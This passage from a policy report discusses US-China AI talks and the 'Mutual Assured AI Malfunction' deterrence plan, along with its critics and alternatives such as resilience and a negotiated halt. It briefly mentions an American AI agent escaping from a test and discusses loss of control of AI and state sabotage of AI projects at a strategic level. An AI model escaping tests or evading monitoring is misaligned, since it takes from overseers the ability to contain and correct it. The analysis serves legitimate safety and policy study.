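Americans suspect the opposite, that China will offer safety in exchange for chips. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if that is all China wants, because a government that adopts safeguards as a grudging concession will not put real effort into them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the September talks. But the first session took place within the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The treasury secretary led the American side, and bargaining comes naturally in that setting.

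Safety in parallel partly answers the Chinese suspicion. If each country adopts only the measures that serve its own security, neither has to slow down as a favour to the other, and China can refuse any American proposal that looks like a trap. China could also propose more of the agenda. Tsinghua CISS observes that China has not set out clear public aims for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

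The United States could make its motives more believable by sharing something first without asking for a concession, as McNaughton did when he described the locks on American nuclear weapons. It would lose little by sharing a detailed report on how an American AI agent escaped from a test. Chinese officials might still call the report a trick, but Chinese engineers could use it to fix the same fault.

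## A plan to manage superintelligence by deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China can deter each other from rushing towards superintelligence by standing ready to sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, when the paper appeared. Their paper is the fullest proposal for deliberately combining AI safety with military strategy. They count losing control of an AI system as a threat to national security, alongside hostile states and terrorists, and want governments to deal with all three together.

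### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

The plan has three parts.

- *Deterrence* restrains powerful states through the threat of sabotage.
- *Nonproliferation* keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states, which threats may not restrain. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and a chip could shut itself down if someone smuggled it abroad. Developers would guard their models' weights, train models to refuse to help with weapons, and check the identity of customers who need dangerous knowledge for their work.
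- *Competitiveness* keeps a country strong in the meantime. It would build drones, bring AI into military command and hacking, and make advanced chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan.

Under this plan, refusal training becomes part of national defence, and the development of military AI short of superintelligence continues. Hendrycks and colleagues think human approval matters more for attacks that could escalate than for each minor engagement. Without it, a small AI error in such an attack might set off a "flash war" before anyone could intervene.

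Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues would ask American laboratories to keep out only terrorists, not a superpower's spies. They think full protection is implausible, and that attempting it would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers on whom American companies rely, and make rivals more nervous.

### How the threat should work

The argument has five steps.

1. A state starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a program that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if progress became only ten times faster overall, the state would fit a decade of it into a year.
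2. Its rivals are in danger whatever happens next. If the state loses control of the resulting superintelligence, everyone may die. If it keeps control, it can invent weapons that its rivals cannot resist, perhaps including ways to disarm their nuclear forces.
3. The rivals can stop the project. They would start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that did not work, they could openly hack the data centre's power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb it.
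4. The state cannot prevent this at a bearable cost. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.
5. Every state knows all this, so none of them starts.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation. In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask American readers to suppose that China was leading and close to building AI that improves itself. The example makes the second step easier to accept, since few Americans would want their government to wait and see.

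They write that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. But they also recommend ways to maintain it, such as states getting better at disabling AI projects with cyberattacks. Other measures would limit the damage. States would tell each other which actions would bring which responses, build large data centres far from cities and open them to inspection. States would also agree not to fortify the data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

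### Safety research under the threat

Under this plan, a state cares about its rival's safety standards because an accident by the rival could kill the state's own people, and the state has the means to act on that concern.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. They want governments to stay near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They also expect a full-speed recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to end in loss of control even with the best current safeguards. Under their plan, rivals would therefore hold each other back while researchers improved ways to shape AI systems' values, isolate the systems from outside networks and monitor them. Eventually, the states might supervise a slow recursion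 together and share the benefits.

This would give alignment researchers time, but solving alignment would not end the standoff. A reliable method of control would remove only one of the two dangers in the second step, because a rival with less reason to fear an accident would still have just as much reason to fear a superintelligence that obeyed its enemy. As in some of the race models, the method might also tempt the state that had it to rush to build superintelligence. To reassure each other, the states would also have to agree on who controls the superintelligence and who benefits from it.

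The plan also conflicts with some other safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to measure deterrence by the number of critical "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers, that could disable a major AI project. A government that took this measure seriously would keep such flaws secret, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos to software companies so they could find and repair flaws of this kind.

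### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven properties that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must see | Missiles in flight | What a rival's researchers and computers are doing |
| What crosses the line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which can arrive by degrees |
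| When the response must come | After the attack | Before the rival finishes, perhaps within months |
| Whether the response works | Almost certainly | Unclear, because projects can hide, move or restart |
| Whether it escalates | The response is itself all-out war | Limited sabotage could grow into a war |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so a country must know who attacked it, and enough of its weapons must survive. MAIM relies instead on preventive sabotage, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also stresses. A saboteur acts before the harm is done, and the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing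 nuclear weapons.

This is a good answer on those two points, but under MAIM a country has a reason to strike early on poor evidence, because it may lose its only chance to act if it waits too long. By contrast, a country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike can wait. The Iranian example is also an easier case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and both China and the United States do.

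Michael Mazarr of RAND, a US research organisation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM keeps states permanently ready to launch one. In an earlier critique, he and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without their plan. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but the plan improves matters only if it helps states see what their rivals are doing.

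### Red lines that are hard to see

Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that a developer can approach full automation gradually, leaving a little more of its research to AI with each new model, and that no single step would seem worth a war. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be in the early stages of this process, because AI agents have become crucial to programming new AI systems.

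Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a state can be vague about how bad an attack must be before it responds. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a rival might miss the moment when a company's AI stopped needing human researchers, and even the company might not be sure when that happened.

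A paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), in *AI and International Security*, gives a technical reason for doubt. A model can do many tasks it would otherwise fail when it has more computing power to reason with before it answers. A spy who stole a model's weights and tested them with little computing power could therefore badly underestimate what the owner could do with a large data centre.

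Pruet and colleagues also describe how a state might feel threatened well before anyone built superintelligence. They imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast, so that ten years bring a century's progress. When the last of America's planned Columbia-class nuclear submarines first deployed, detection science would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. A ban on automated AI research would not prevent this. The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed had no confidence that they could predict such effects. Pruet and colleagues therefore call on AI laboratories to supply better technical information, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War.

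Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. States need inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. But a state can't use the threat well until it can tell when to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with spying, which is easy now because security at most laboratories is lax. That start is possible only while the laboratories remain fairly insecure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, concludes that supporters of MAIM should oppose the strictest level of security for AI companies.

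The last disagreement about visibility concerns how fast a recursion would happen. Abecassis worries that it might be over before anyone outside identified it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years, which would leave time to respond if spies recognised it early.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a model if someone corrupts a later one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games about superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other and both continue more slowly.

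A delay may not deter anyone when the prize is so large. Suppose a government values world dominance at 100 times the cost of trying for it. The attempt is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of success, so sabotage would have to work at least 99% of the time to deter it. A cautious government would want better odds, and one that feared losing control of its own AI would value the prize less. But a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, as Mazarr and his RAND colleagues pointed out, so it might as well try.

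Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a rival that goes ahead. The rival must spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and its fortifications reveal its intentions. This is reasonable, but much weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to try.

The rival can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they observe that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think an obvious intelligence explosion might frighten a government into taking the same risk.

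Delaney puts rough odds on the argument, with the United States in the lead:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence
- a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that America would then back down to avoid a world war.

Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, and the result would fall to 15% if each were ten points lower or rise to 39% if each were ten points higher. Even 39% is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that MAIM is the default.

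### Civilian research as a military target

Governments treat training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as unthinkable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM would require both attitudes to change. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change and think they should. In their view, a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and sabotaging it would be self-defence.

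The plan's greatest drawback for anyone who wants to keep civilian AI out of war may be that it exposes civilian data centres to attack. Private companies build America's frontier models, and a data centre that trains them may also serve hospitals and shops. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that rivals can spare data centres that only run consumer services. But if states accept attacks on a company's research before anyone has turned it into a weapon, a government could use that as an excuse to cripple a competitor's economy.

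Hendrycks and Khoja rightly note that spies and military hackers need little encouragement to prepare such operations. But because a threat has to be known to deter anyone, MAIM would also give a government a public justification for carrying them out, which secret preparations do not.

### Resilience instead of threats

Two proposals from RAND rely on resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would prepare its society for attacks and accidents involving AI, with better defences for infrastructure and more work on alignment and control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise hope to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

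Mazarr wants to harden and disperse data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack them. In practice, this is nearly the opposite of MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody can race without risking an attack. If one country hardened its data centres while its rival believed in MAIM, the rival would probably think that the country was about to make a dash for superintelligence.

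The better choice depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps, none giving one country an absolute advantage, and sees no sign that either government currently thinks otherwise. If he is right, a preventive attack would achieve little, and resilience is clearly the safer policy. But if AI research suddenly accelerated, a well-protected project would be very hard for outsiders to stop, even after its developers had lost control of it.

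### A negotiated halt

States could instead agree not to build superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to control it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

A halt and a stable form of MAIM need much the same verification, because in both cases states have to know where the AI chips are and how they are being used. Delaney therefore recommends research on verification whether or not one supports MAIM. But under MAIM each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far, while under a treaty the states would agree on the limit beforehand. They would not need to threaten each other as long as each preferred a halt to a race and could see that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman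 argue that both countries should prefer a halt.

Some advocates of a halt would use force to uphold it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states would never accept a halt without some way to stop violations, and they present deterrence as a route to such an agreement.

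Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Either would be far easier for inspectors to monitor than automated research. Such a limit would also apply to military and civilian AI alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. But countries would forgo some of the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI, and their armed forces would have to do without stronger models. Defence ministries would find MAIM much easier to accept, because it lets armed forces use any AI short of superintelligence.
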